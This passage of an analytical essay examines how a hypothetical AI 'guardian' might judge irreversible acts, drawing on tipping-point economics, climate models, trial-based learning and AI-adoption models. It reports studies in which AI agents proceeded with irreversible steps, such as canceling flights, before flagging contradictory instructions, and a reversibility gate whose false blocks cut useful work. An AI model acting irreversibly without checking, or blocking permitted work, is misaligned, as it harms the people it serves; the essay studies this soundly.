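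Detection did not always help, either. In the hardest version of the cube task, about 95 percent of attempts ended with the cube permanently out of reach, whether the arm had no protection, a learned safety system, or a system with perfect knowledge of what was recoverable. The arm could not reach around to stop a cube that was already sliding. A guardian that recognizes an irreversible process only after it has started could also be unable to stop it.

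Software agents, which book flights or edit files on someone's behalf, often fail to stop when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, and the other differed by a single detail that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing fact or contradictory instructions. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Acting at random would score at most 25 percent.

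More worryingly, the models were hardly more likely to refuse when an act would change something (63 percent of runs) than when the task only asked for information (62 percent). Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues ran these tests in the first half of 2026, so the tests did not cover the newer models in Zhang's study. They also found that models' skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to stopping when they should, which is a reason not to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

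People may not even agree on which acts are irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 software tools on a five-level scale, from tools that leave nothing to undo to those whose effects nobody can take back. Many tools come with their own hints about whether they are destructive. Translated into the same scale, these hints differed from the classification for 118 of 481 tools. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system. Only 75 matched, while 67 were higher on the scale and six were lower. This was not an independent check, since Sufi had helped write the classification and mostly approved batches of AI suggestions, but it shows how much the ratings depend on details of definition, such as whether it matters that an outsider has already seen a change.

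Waghmare and Sufi's definition of exact restoration is useful beyond software. It requires that somebody has a full record of the earlier state, that whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Many political reforms would fail all three conditions within a year.

Their experiments also show how an act can become harder to undo over time. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. Merging the versions worked when the two people had changed different paragraphs, but not when their edits overlapped. A law or an institution would also become harder to undo as people built their lives around it. A guardian would therefore need to estimate p for a particular date, because an act that is easy to reverse next year may not be in thirty years.

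They placed 115 of the 536 tools, about 21 percent, in the least reversible class. This is a share of tools, not actions, but it suggests that the 1 percent in the detector example could be far too low in some settings. If 20 percent of acts were irreversible, an act that the same detector didn't flag would have a 2.6 percent chance of being irreversible. The guardian would then have to hold everything once L exceeded about 300, instead of about 7,500.

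### What blocking costs

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested a checkpoint that pauses an AI agent when it lacks necessary information, cannot confirm the current situation or does not have approval for an important step. In 144 scenarios with seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions, close to the detector's 90 percent. Usability in authorized scenarios was 75 to 92 percent. Counting the shortfall from 100 percent as false alarms gives a rate of 8 to 25 percent, compared with 5 percent for the detector.

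That difference could determine whether flags are useful. With 1 percent of acts irreversible and L at 100, a false-alarm rate above about 10 percent would push the share of irreversible acts among the flagged ones below the cut-off, so the guardian should release flagged acts too. The comparison is rough because hazardous acts are not the same as irreversible ones. But a 90 percent catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the share of all acts that are irreversible.

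A second experiment blocked acts only because they seemed hard to undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse an agent's next action. The gate scores the sequence from 0 to 1, based on its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 or it finds no complete sequence. They tested it with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, making 150 attempts for each combination.

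Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models' scores fell. In the shop, one of the strongest models fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This is roughly what we would expect from the cut-off rule. A weaker model makes more mistakes, so its q is lower and blocking it prevents more harm for each useful act delayed. Kang and colleagues treat such an explanation as possible but unproven. They also warn that task scores do not directly measure the harm prevented, so the results are better evidence of the harm done by false blocks than of the gate's benefits.

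The gate also applied the same threshold to every action, regardless of its value. A guardian that did this would make the same mistake on a larger scale, delaying a valuable medicine as long as a trivial convenience if both were equally hard to withdraw.

### From canceled flights to civilizations

All of these studies examine acts very different from those a guardian would review. Millions of people have cancelled flights, as an agent might, and anyone can check within minutes whether the seat is still available. Nobody has settled a galaxy or redesigned human biology, and it might take centuries to find out whether a later generation could undo either. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that even real robots lack the saved states that made the study's labels possible. A guardian could not rewind history to search for a way back, and if historians found none, that would not prove none existed.

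Robots' detectors of irreversible acts fail on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that a guardian's detector may also fail. The guardian could train it on dams, laws and software, but the acts that matter most would resemble none of these.

The guardian would also struggle to measure its detector's error rate. With L at 10,000, the detector in the example had to miss no more than about 7 percent of irreversible acts before any act could pass. To be 95 percent confident of that, the guardian would have to watch the detector catch at least 42 known irreversible acts in a row, all comparable to the ones it will face later, and it is hard to see where so many cases would come from. For its most important decisions, a guardian would need a specific account of how people could reverse the act, who could do it, and for how long, because it could not rely on a detector's track record.

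## Acting near an unknown point of no return

The cut-off for a single act works if people can estimate the chance that the act is irreversible. But some lasting harms depend on the combined effect of many acts. A government that takes over one more local power each year could hand any one of them back, but at some degree of centralization nobody may be left who could make it do so. One more ton of carbon dioxide makes no visible difference to an ice sheet, but at some temperature the ice will keep melting even if the warming stops. Such a level is called a *point of no return*, tipping point or threshold, and usually nobody knows where it is.

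### If people notice the crossing at once

Suppose, with invented figures, that a point of no return is equally likely to lie at any of the next 1,000 acts. Each act brings a benefit of 1, and crossing the point causes a loss of 800. The first act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing, so its expected loss is 0.8 and people should go ahead. If nothing happens, the point must lie among the remaining 999 acts, so the next act is slightly riskier. After 200 harmless acts, the chance is 1 in 800 and the expected loss has risen to 1, matching the benefit, so people should stop even though the point is, on average, still about 400 acts away.

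In general, people should stop when the benefit of one more unit equals h × L, where L is the loss from crossing the point of no return and h is the hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that the point lies within the next unit, given that it does not lie before that unit.

The economist Murray Kemp studied this problem in 1976 as that of eating a cake of unknown size. In the 1990s, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied it to natural resources and found a range of levels within which people should stay where they are (Li, Crépin and Lindahl 2024, *The Economics of Tipping Points*). In the example, the range begins at 200 acts and ends at the level people would choose if there were no danger. People who inherit 600 harmless acts should not add another, because its expected harm would be 2. They should not undo any either, because the present level has proved safe and each act undone would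 lose a benefit of 1. Two societies with the same values can therefore both be right to stop at very different levels.

*Threatening Thresholds* (Diekert, 2015) models a resource that renews itself fully each period but collapses for good if people use more than some unknown amount in any one period. The best plan is to raise use once, if at all, and then stay at the new level. Surviving the increase shows that the new level is safe, but it does not show how near the limit is. Anyone who would want a second increase should therefore have included it in the first. Diekert compares this to walking towards a cliff in the dark, where covering the same distance in shorter steps is no safer.

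How far people should go depends on what they already have. The next table applies Diekert's formula to a case where quadrupling use doubles its benefit, the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and benefits count for 5 percent less with each period of delay.

| Use known to be safe | Best increase | Chance that the increase causes a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35% |
| 10 | 25 | 28% |
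| 20 | 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 5 | 7% |
| 35 or more | 0 | 0% |

The chance of ruin that people should accept falls from one in three if they have nothing to lose to zero if they can already use 35 units safely.

The advice to go in one step assumes that overshooting by a little is as bad as overshooting by a lot. Diekert contrasts this with a model by Rafael Rob, in which firms add capacity to a market of unknown size. A large overshoot costs those firms much more than a small one, so they do better to expand gradually. Diekert also assumes that people get no warning as they approach the point of no return. A guardian would have to check both assumptions before allowing a single large step.

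### Unknown thresholds in the climate

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. Crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate behaves. The policymaker in the model assumes that the threshold lies above every temperature the world has already reached, so the risk of crossing it in any year depends on how far the temperature rises above its previous record.

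Emissions then have two effects that a model without thresholds leaves out. They make crossing more likely, and they may do more harm after a crossing than before it. In Lemoine and Traeger's main simulations, these effects raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports the same fall in peak warming and finds that possible tipping points raise the tax more strongly as time goes on. Their follow-up, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), includes three tipping points, where crossing one can change the chances of crossing the others. Together these nearly double today's best carbon tax, lower peak warming by about 1°C, and raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

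The same uneventful record can support a faster or slower rise in the tax, depending partly on what the policymaker believes at the start. According to Li and colleagues, Lemoine and Traeger assume that a threshold definitely exists below some maximum temperature. Each safe tenth of a degree of warming therefore narrows the range where the threshold could be, as in the example with 1,000 acts, and the best tax grows faster than the economy. Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski assumed in 2018 that there might be no danger at all. In their model, people become more hopeful with every uneventful year, and the best tax can grow more slowly than the economy.

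An unknown threshold does not always justify staying below it, either. Ayong Le Kama, Pommeret and Prieur (2011), in *Optimal Emission Policy under the Risk of Irreversible Pollution*, find that accounting for the risk leads to more conservative consumption and emissions decisions, but they cannot rule out cases in which the best policy still ends in irreversible damage.

### If the harm comes years later

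Surviving a given level so far does not show that it is safe if harm follows only after a delay. An ice sheet could pass its threshold decades before anyone could tell. Armstrong McKay et al., in *Reassessment of climate tipping elements*, put warming at about 1.1°C, which is already within the lower end of the estimated range for some tipping points, so the world may have crossed one without anyone knowing.

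Return to the 1,000 acts, and suppose that people carried out the first 200 in a rush and then stopped. Before they observe anything else, there is a 20 percent chance that they have crossed the point. Suppose also that, after a crossing, the harm arrives at a constant rate of 10 percent a year. If people have crossed, the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. If they have not, ten quiet years are certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they have crossed is now

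(0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent

After twenty quiet years it is about 3 percent. With q as the starting chance, a as the yearly rate at which harm arrives and t as the number of quiet years, the general formula is

q·e^(−at) / (q·e^(−at) + 1 − q)

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, use this formula for the simplest case in their model. It shows how much depends on the speed of the harm:

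| Quiet years | Chance of having crossed, if harm arrives at 10% a year | The same, if harm arrives at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 8% |

With the slower harm, it takes a century to learn what a decade reveals about the faster one.

The timing of past acts also matters. In each case below, people have carried out the same 200 acts and seen no harm, and the rate is 10 percent a year.

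| When people carried out the acts | Chance that they have crossed |
|---|---|
| All of them twenty years ago | 3% |
| Ten a year for the last twenty years | 10% |
| All of them one year ago | 18% |

An absence of harm is therefore weak evidence of safety soon after a fast change, and much stronger evidence after a long pause. If people have just doubled something and nothing has gone wrong, that shows very little unless the harm would have come quickly. To tell these three cases apart, a guardian would need to know when people first reached each level, as well as the current total.

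### Going on or pulling back

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) use the *legacy* of the past to mean the chance that people have already crossed the point of no return, given that no harm has appeared. Their planner controls a total that can go up or down, and the damage may depend on how high the total is when the harm arrives. Lowering the total before then could therefore reduce the damage even if the point of no return has already been crossed.

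The planner's best policy depends on which of two levels is higher:

- QE, the level at which the planner would stop if it were certain that nobody had crossed yet
- QD, the level at which the planner would hold the total if it were certain that the harm was on its way

Delay on its own is a reason to go further, because later harm counts for less today. If harm arrives at rate a and the discount rate is i, a future loss of 1 is worth a/(a + i) today, on average. With a at 10 percent and i at 5 percent, this is two-thirds. The loss of 800 in the example then counts as 533, and people who were certain that they had not crossed the point of no return would stop at QE, which is about 467 acts instead of 200. If the loss is 800 regardless of the total, holding back would gain nothing once the harm was on its way, so QD has no limit.

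In practice the planner is certain of neither. Let π be the legacy, and let L′ be the amount by which the loss grows for each unit added to the total. The expected cost of going one unit beyond the highest level so far is then

a/(a + i) × [(1 − π) × hL + π × L′]

If people have not yet crossed, the next unit might make them do so, which costs hL on average. If they have, it can only make the coming damage worse, by L′. A larger legacy shifts the weight from hL to L′. The effect on caution depends on which of them is larger, as these invented figures show:

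| Legacy | Cost of one more unit if hL is 10 and L′ is 2 | Cost of one more unit if hL is 2 and L′ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 5.6 |

In the middle column, the main danger is setting off the harm, and QE is lower than QD. A larger legacy makes it more likely that people have already set off the harm, so they gain less by holding back and the planner becomes less cautious. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In the right-hand column, the main danger is being at a high level when the harm arrives, and QD is lower than QE. A larger legacy then makes the planner more cautious and may justify bringing the total down.

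They illustrate both cases with an epidemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse after a delay. If the planner cares mainly about production, the simulated infections start at 32 and only rise. They would stop rising at 50 if there were no legacy, and at 110 if a collapse were certain. If the planner cares mainly about preventing deaths and begins with 230 infections, any legacy justifies a complete lockdown, and a larger legacy justifies a longer one. As time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown and infections return to 230. They do not go higher, because the absence of a collapse is evidence only about infection levels already reached.

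This pattern of retreat and return does not appear in Diekert's model. Diekert finds that people should take at most one step even if the collapse comes after a delay. But in that model the resource collapses completely no matter how much people are using at the time, so pulling back would save nothing.

A simplified version of Liski and Salanié's carbon-budget example gives a break-even point for pulling back. Let u be the benefit of one unit and v the extra damage it causes if it is still part of the total when the harm arrives. Lowering the total by one unit for a year postpones the benefit, at a cost of iu. The chance that harm arrives during the year is aπ. If it does, people avoid v but never get to enjoy u. Pulling back is therefore worthwhile if

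aπ(v − u) > iu

With a at 10 percent, i at 5 percent and v six times u, this holds when the legacy is above 10 percent. If the legacy starts at 20 percent, people should pull back at first, but after about eight quiet years it will have fallen to 10 percent and holding back will no longer be worthwhile. If v is less than one and a half times u, pulling back is not worthwhile even if the harm is certain to come.

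A guardian would often hear that it is too late to stop, and this can be a sound argument. In the carbon-budget example, the best budget is unlimited if pulling back is never worthwhile and the legacy is high enough. But the argument works only if people have probably crossed the point of no return already and the damage will be about as bad however far they go. Those who make it usually defend only the first premise. The second seems doubtful for an ice sheet, since continued warming would probably speed up the melting and add other harms.

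Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why the Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, thought that nobody could contain the virus and that lockdowns would only delay its spread, whereas Finland and Norway acted early to suppress it. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured these beliefs separately from the policies, and the countries could also have differed in how much risk they would accept.

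### Why good news can be a reason to slow down

In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the total can only rise. Once it passes an unknown point, there is a constant chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends all further benefits. Because people cannot pull back and a higher total does not make the catastrophe worse, the model resembles the case where a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious. Three effects determine how fast people should let the total rise.

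Under the *irreversibility effect*, people hold back because everything they do brings the point closer and can't be undone. An older result about learning has the same name, but this effect exists even if everyone knows where the point is. If they do know, they should slow down as they approach it, then go at full speed once they have passed it, because caution no longer helps.

Under the *pseudo-learning effect*, each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the point of no return is still ahead, so people have more reason to avoid crossing it and should slow down further. Guillouet and Martimort distinguish this from true learning, in which people find out about a crossing as soon as it happens.

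The *end-of-support effect* works the other way. As the total nears the top of the range in which the point of no return could lie (the support of its probability distribution), people become almost certain that they have passed the point, and they speed up again.

A simulation with only two possible locations for the point of no return shows how strong the first two effects can be. The point is either at the start or at a total of 10 units, full speed is 2 units a year, and crossing it leads to catastrophe at a rate of 100 percent a year, or after one year on average. The discount rate is 1 percent. People who know that the point is at 10 should start at 0.59 units a year and slow to 0.20 when they reach it after about 25 years. People who think there is a 90 percent chance that they have already crossed should start at 1.85. If no catastrophe occurs, that chance falls to about 6 percent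 within five years, and by then they should be going more slowly than the people who always knew the point was ahead. But they have already covered more of the distance, so they reach 10 sooner, after about 18 years.

In this simulation the end-of-support effect changes the final speed by only about a millionth of a unit. It matters more if the point of no return could lie anywhere within a range, because people should then return almost to full speed just before the top of the range. This is the least trustworthy of the three effects for a guardian, because it depends on knowing the highest level at which the point could lie. A guardian that set this limit too low would give up caution while the point was still ahead.

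Years without visible damage can make people more confident that they have not crossed the point of no return. If they cannot reduce the damage that crossing would cause, they should slow down as that confidence grows. But if they have pulled back to reduce the damage, the same confidence is a reason to return to their earlier level of activity.

### How far to trust a quiet pause

These calculations assume that people know how quickly harm would follow a crossing. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of harm appearing after a crossing is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent, and that the starting chance of having crossed is again 20 percent. After twenty years without harm, the chance of having crossed is about 11 percent instead of 3 percent. Most of that 11 percent comes from the slower rate, at which harm would probably not have appeared within twenty years. Another thirty years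 without harm lowers the chance only to about 7 percent.

A constant rate also means that harm could arrive the day after a crossing. Liski and Salanié chose this assumption to keep the model manageable, since the planner then needs to know only the current total, the highest total so far and the legacy from the past. But some harms cannot appear so soon. If a change in how people raise their children did damage only when those children ran the country, the first twenty quiet years would be no evidence of safety. A guardian would need to estimate when the harm could first become visible and count quiet years only from then.

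The risk of crossing may also depend on how long people stay at a level, as well as how high it is. ICCI's *Every Increment of Warming Above 1.5°C Increases the Risk* describes research on what would happen if the world warmed by more than 1.5°C and later cooled. The risk of crossing tipping points for ice sheets, an Atlantic ocean current and the Amazon rainforest grew with both the peak temperature and the time spent above 1.5°C in that research. If governments followed their 2020 pledges until 2100, the chance of crossing would be between 10 and 90 percent, with a median of 30 percent, even if temperatures later returned to 1.5°C.

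Anne-Sophie Crépin and Eric Nævdal model this with a separate quantity, stress, which builds up while the total is high and fades at a steady rate. A regime shift happens when the stress, rather than the total itself, passes an unknown threshold. Li and colleagues give the equation as

ds/dt = αx − γs

where s is the stress, x is the total, α measures how quickly the total creates stress and γ how quickly stress fades. If people raise x to a new level and hold it there, stress climbs towards αx/γ. With γ at 5 percent a year, it gets 39 percent of the way in ten years and 95 percent in sixty. A level that people have survived for a decade has therefore had less than half of its eventual effect.

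Suppose the threshold lies at 80 percent of the eventual stress. People would then cross it after about 32 years without raising the total. If they cut the total by a quarter at any time before then, they would never cross it. A guardian that froze an activity at a high level and waited for reassurance could therefore cross the threshold during the pause.

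## Choosing between waiting, small trials and outside advice

Most of the models so far assume passive learning, in which information arrives whatever anyone does. In *active learning*, someone has to act to get the information. For example, decades of study may not show how people would live under a new form of government unless some of them try it. If a guardian blocks an act whose effects can only be learned by trying it, it may know no more about them in a hundred years than it does today.

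Fishery managers face this problem regularly. LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues (2018), in *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning*, distinguish a passive manager, who only updates beliefs as evidence comes in, from an active manager, who also chooses actions for what they will reveal and accepts a worse result this year to make better decisions later. If a fishery has only ever allowed small catches, its manager may have to allow larger ones for a while to find out how productive the stock is. In other fisheries, the manager learns more by reducing the catch, which looks like ordinary caution. LaRiviere and colleagues conclude that greater uncertainty does not always justify more precaution, partly because such experiments can be risky.

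### If only development reveals its effects

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns passively. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, objected that if people can find out what development is worth only by developing, they will never find out by preserving everything. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same argument independently.

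Fisher and Hanemann conceded that the case for some development is stronger if development is the only source of information. But they thought the practical importance of this point depended on two factual questions: whether the information comes only from development, and how much development is needed to get it.

On the first question, they accepted that development may be the only way to settle doubts about its gains, as with offshore oil, but thought that research could usually settle doubts about what it would destroy. A plan to develop the land may prompt that research, but the knowledge still comes from the research. Research also costs money, so people should pay for it only if they expect it to be worth more than it costs. Graham-Tomasi adds that people will often learn more by conserving, which strengthens the case for holding back.

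The second question affects how much waiting is worth. Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 if preserved and, with even odds, either 180 or nothing if developed (the figures are invented). Development is worth 90 on average. If people will learn what development would be worth without having to develop, as in the original dam example, waiting is worth 140. If only development reveals its value, waiting is worth 100, because people who learn nothing will keep preserving the land.

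Now suppose people develop a share f of the land as a trial. That share is worth 90f on average. If the trial reveals the answer, the rest is worth 140(1 − f), because people can still choose how to use it. The total is 140 − 50f. A trial on 1 percent of the land is worth 139.5, almost as much as free information, and a trial on half of it is worth 115. Skipping the trial is better only if learning requires developing more than 80 percent of the land.

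Freeman assumed that any development at all reveals the whole answer. In that case a tiny trial is enough, and people keep nearly all of the option. Real trials may teach less. Fisher and Hanemann call the relation between the amount of development and the amount of knowledge the "information production function", and they argue that the right policy depends crucially on its shape. If a trial on a share f reveals the answer with probability r, and an inconclusive trial leaves the odds unchanged, the land is worth

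90f + (1 − f)(100 + 40r)

The best size for the trial then depends on how r grows with f:

| How the trial teaches | Best share to develop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any development reveals the answer | As little as possible | Almost 140 |
| The chance of an answer is the square root of the share | 25% | 112.5 |
| The chance of an answer equals the share | 37.5% | 105.6 |
| Only developing everything reveals the answer | None | 100 |

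Developing all of the land at once is worth 90, so it is never the best choice here. Freeman's argument weakens the case for waiting, but in this example it supports a trial rather than full development.

### What makes a trial useful

A trial keeps most of the option if it is small and separable, meaning that a failure stays within the trial and leaves people free to decide about everything else. Its results must also predict what would happen on a large scale. These requirements often conflict. Releasing engineered mosquitoes on a remote island is safer than releasing them on the mainland, but it reveals less about the effects of mainland predators, winds and people.

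In *Environmental Policy Making*, Harris asks similar questions about how irreversible a step in government regulation is and how much it would reveal. Harris points out that regulators, who often prefer to wait for better data, are assuming that acting is hard to undo. He argues that a modest early rule can be easy to withdraw and can itself produce the missing data.

The herbicide cyanazine is Harris's best example. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a review after learning that the chemical caused birth defects in laboratory animals. Some wells also contained traces of it. Rather than ban cyanazine, the agency required warning labels, told farmers not to spray where the water table was high or the soil let water through easily, and ordered the manufacturers to monitor the water. By early 1988, samples from 200 wells in vulnerable areas had shown no detectable residue.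 The agency then lifted the restriction on where farmers could spray, leaving the new label text as the main change.

Without such limits, people can learn of a harm only after it has happened, as they did with the pesticide ethylene dibromide. By 1977 an international agency had classified it as a cause of cancer in animals, but in 1980 the EPA still proposed to let farmers go on treating soil with it. The EPA suspended this use in 1983, after the chemical had turned up in the groundwater of four states.

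Waiting can also make it harder to change course later. In the late 1970s, American car makers planned to switch a quarter of their light passenger cars to diesel engines, whose fumes contain substances known to cause cancer in animals. Better evidence on the risk to people was about five years away. By then the companies might have spent so much of a planned $3–4 billion on diesel technology that strict limits would have been too expensive. The EPA proposed a moderate limit immediately and left open a stricter one for later, though few drivers ended up wanting diesel cars.

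A guardian could likewise permit an act under conditions that produce evidence, instead of simply allowing or blocking it. The diesel case suggests that each trial should also have an end date and a cap on how much people may invest in it. Otherwise, the trial may become permanent before anyone has judged the results.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models businesses adopting AI. In the model, greater uncertainty about future technology raises the value of both waiting and running a trial, so uncertainty alone does not show that a trial is better. A trial is better exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, also warns that "start small" is incomplete advice unless those skills carry over to the full-scale system.

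### Should AI adoption be fast or slow?

Economists have built two models of how fast society should adopt AI that may prove harmful. The models lead to different conclusions, mainly because learning works differently in each.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals this. Each sector that has switched then goes back to the old technology, unless it turns out to be stuck with the new one and its continuing damage. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology is safe. This learning is passive because the rate at which the disaster would arrive does not depend on how many sectors have switched.

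A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds

m × a × s × K

where m is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, a is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, s is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and K is the lasting loss if it were. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, m starts at 20 percent, a is 5 percent a year and s is one half, so the yearly gain must exceed 0.5 percent of the lasting loss. After twenty quiet years m has fallen to about 8 percent, and a gain of 0.2 percent is enough. Sectors where the technology could do least damage switch first.

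The example assumes that damage in a stuck sector would be between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology, and that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Solving the model for two rates of improvement in the new technology gives these dates:

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
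| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. People start adopting the faster-improving technology sooner, because it overtakes the old one by a useful margin earlier, but it takes longer to spread everywhere. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. Another is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

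In this model, private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some "regulatory sandbox" always improves on leaving firms alone. Such a sandbox lets sectors with low potential damage choose freely and makes the others wait until a set date.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of possible uses adopted in the first, so using AI in 30 percent of cases gives a 30 percent chance of finding the harm, and not using it gives no chance. Gans compares this with "lab learning", a simpler form of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, in which researchers have a fixed chance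 of finding the harm regardless of how widely AI is used.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first, and a laboratory would detect harm half the time. On present evidence, AI is worth using if the chance of harm is 20 percent, because the expected damage of 0.8 is less than the benefit of 1, but not if the chance is 27 percent, because the expected damage is then 1.08. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

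| How people learn | Reversible, 20% chance of harm | Reversible, 27% chance of harm | Irreversible, 20% chance of harm | Irreversible, 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Through use | 100% | 100% | 69% | 45% |

(These figures come from solving the model directly, because some formulas in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips. The slips don't change the pattern.)

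If people can stop using AI later, laboratory research gives them no reason to change what they do now. Learning through use gives pessimists a reason to adopt at once, because full use will reveal whether AI is harmful and they can stop if it is. In this example, adopting at once makes sense for them up to a 39 percent chance of harm.

If use can't be stopped once it starts, optimists who would otherwise choose full use should choose none when they can learn from laboratory research, because they can wait for the answer without risking anything. If they can learn only through use, the best choice is a compromise. Optimists should hold back a little in case they discover harm they can't undo, and pessimists should use more than they otherwise would, because they will learn nothing by abstaining.

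So the disagreement is mostly about whether people have to use a technology to find out if it is harmful. Irreversibility also matters, but it does not by itself favor waiting. In the table, when the chance of harm is 27 percent, the best initial level of use is higher for an irreversible technology that people can study only by using it than for one they can study in a laboratory.

Gans's assumption that learning is proportional to use also matters, for the reason Fisher and Hanemann gave. The argument for a large trial weakens as more can be learned from a small one. If the chance of finding harm were the square root of the share in use, small trials would reveal relatively more, and the best levels in the last two columns would fall from 69 and 45 percent to about 51 and 29 percent.

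Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, where the test resembles real use, but doubts that they can predict how people will change their behavior. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn and suggest that future models include experiments in a few sectors.

AI in schools, which both papers mention, shows why the choice is difficult. Testers can check in advance whether an AI tutor gives wrong answers, but they may need real classrooms to find out whether students stop making an effort. Yet schools that depend on the technology may be unable to give it up even after the harm is clear. A trial in a few schools, while others keep their old methods, would address both concerns better than a general release or a ban. Gans also recommends funding several different AI designs, so that there is an alternative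 if the leading one proves harmful.

### When even a trial could be permanent

If a trial in ten schools fails, other schools are still free to choose. But some actions can't be tried on a small scale. An organism that reproduces can spread worldwide from a single release, and a self-copying space probe could spread even further. A trial can also cause harm that appears only years later, for example by crossing a hidden point of no return, so seeing no harm at first may prove little.

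In the simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to show that no learner can reliably choose the better action without help.

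No rule can guarantee a good result here. An agent that always picks the first action fails in the world where that action leads to Hell. If it picks at random, there is a possible world in which it ends up in Hell at least half the time, whatever probabilities it uses. It can't try both actions and keep the better one, because it can't undo whichever it tries first. If it may also stand still, it can avoid Hell by doing so, but then it will never reach Heaven or learn which action leads there.

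Most theories of machine learning avoid this problem. Many assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone will periodically return it to the start. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell is a success because it can't do any better there. A guardian should not use this standard, because people could meet it even after losing something irreplaceable, by making the best of what was left.

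### Learning from a mentor

An agent that cannot safely try an action may be able to ask someone who knows. Plaut and colleagues give their agent a mentor, who shows on request what they would do in the present situation. The agent never sees its rewards and starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it learns only from the mentor. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The agent uses the mentor's earlier answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
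2. It looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor actually took that action, and measures how similar that situation is to the present one.
3. If they are similar enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, even in familiar situations, to correct its predictions.

The damage stays small for two reasons. The method can learn the mentor's behavior well enough that wrong predictions are fairly rare. When a prediction is wrong, the agent still takes an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation, so the harm is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The total harm is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the most harm that each can do. The agent defines "similar" more strictly when it expects to make more decisions, and this bound shrinks towards zero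 as the number of decisions grows.

According to the theorem, as the number of decisions grows, the average gap between the agent's and the mentor's results approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help. This holds even when some mistakes are permanent and the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice.

Asking for help is not enough by itself. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. This is because the mentor may follow a rule so complicated that past answers hardly help to predict the next one. The guarantee requires a rule simple enough that the agent could learn it by ordinary methods if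 mistakes did no lasting harm.

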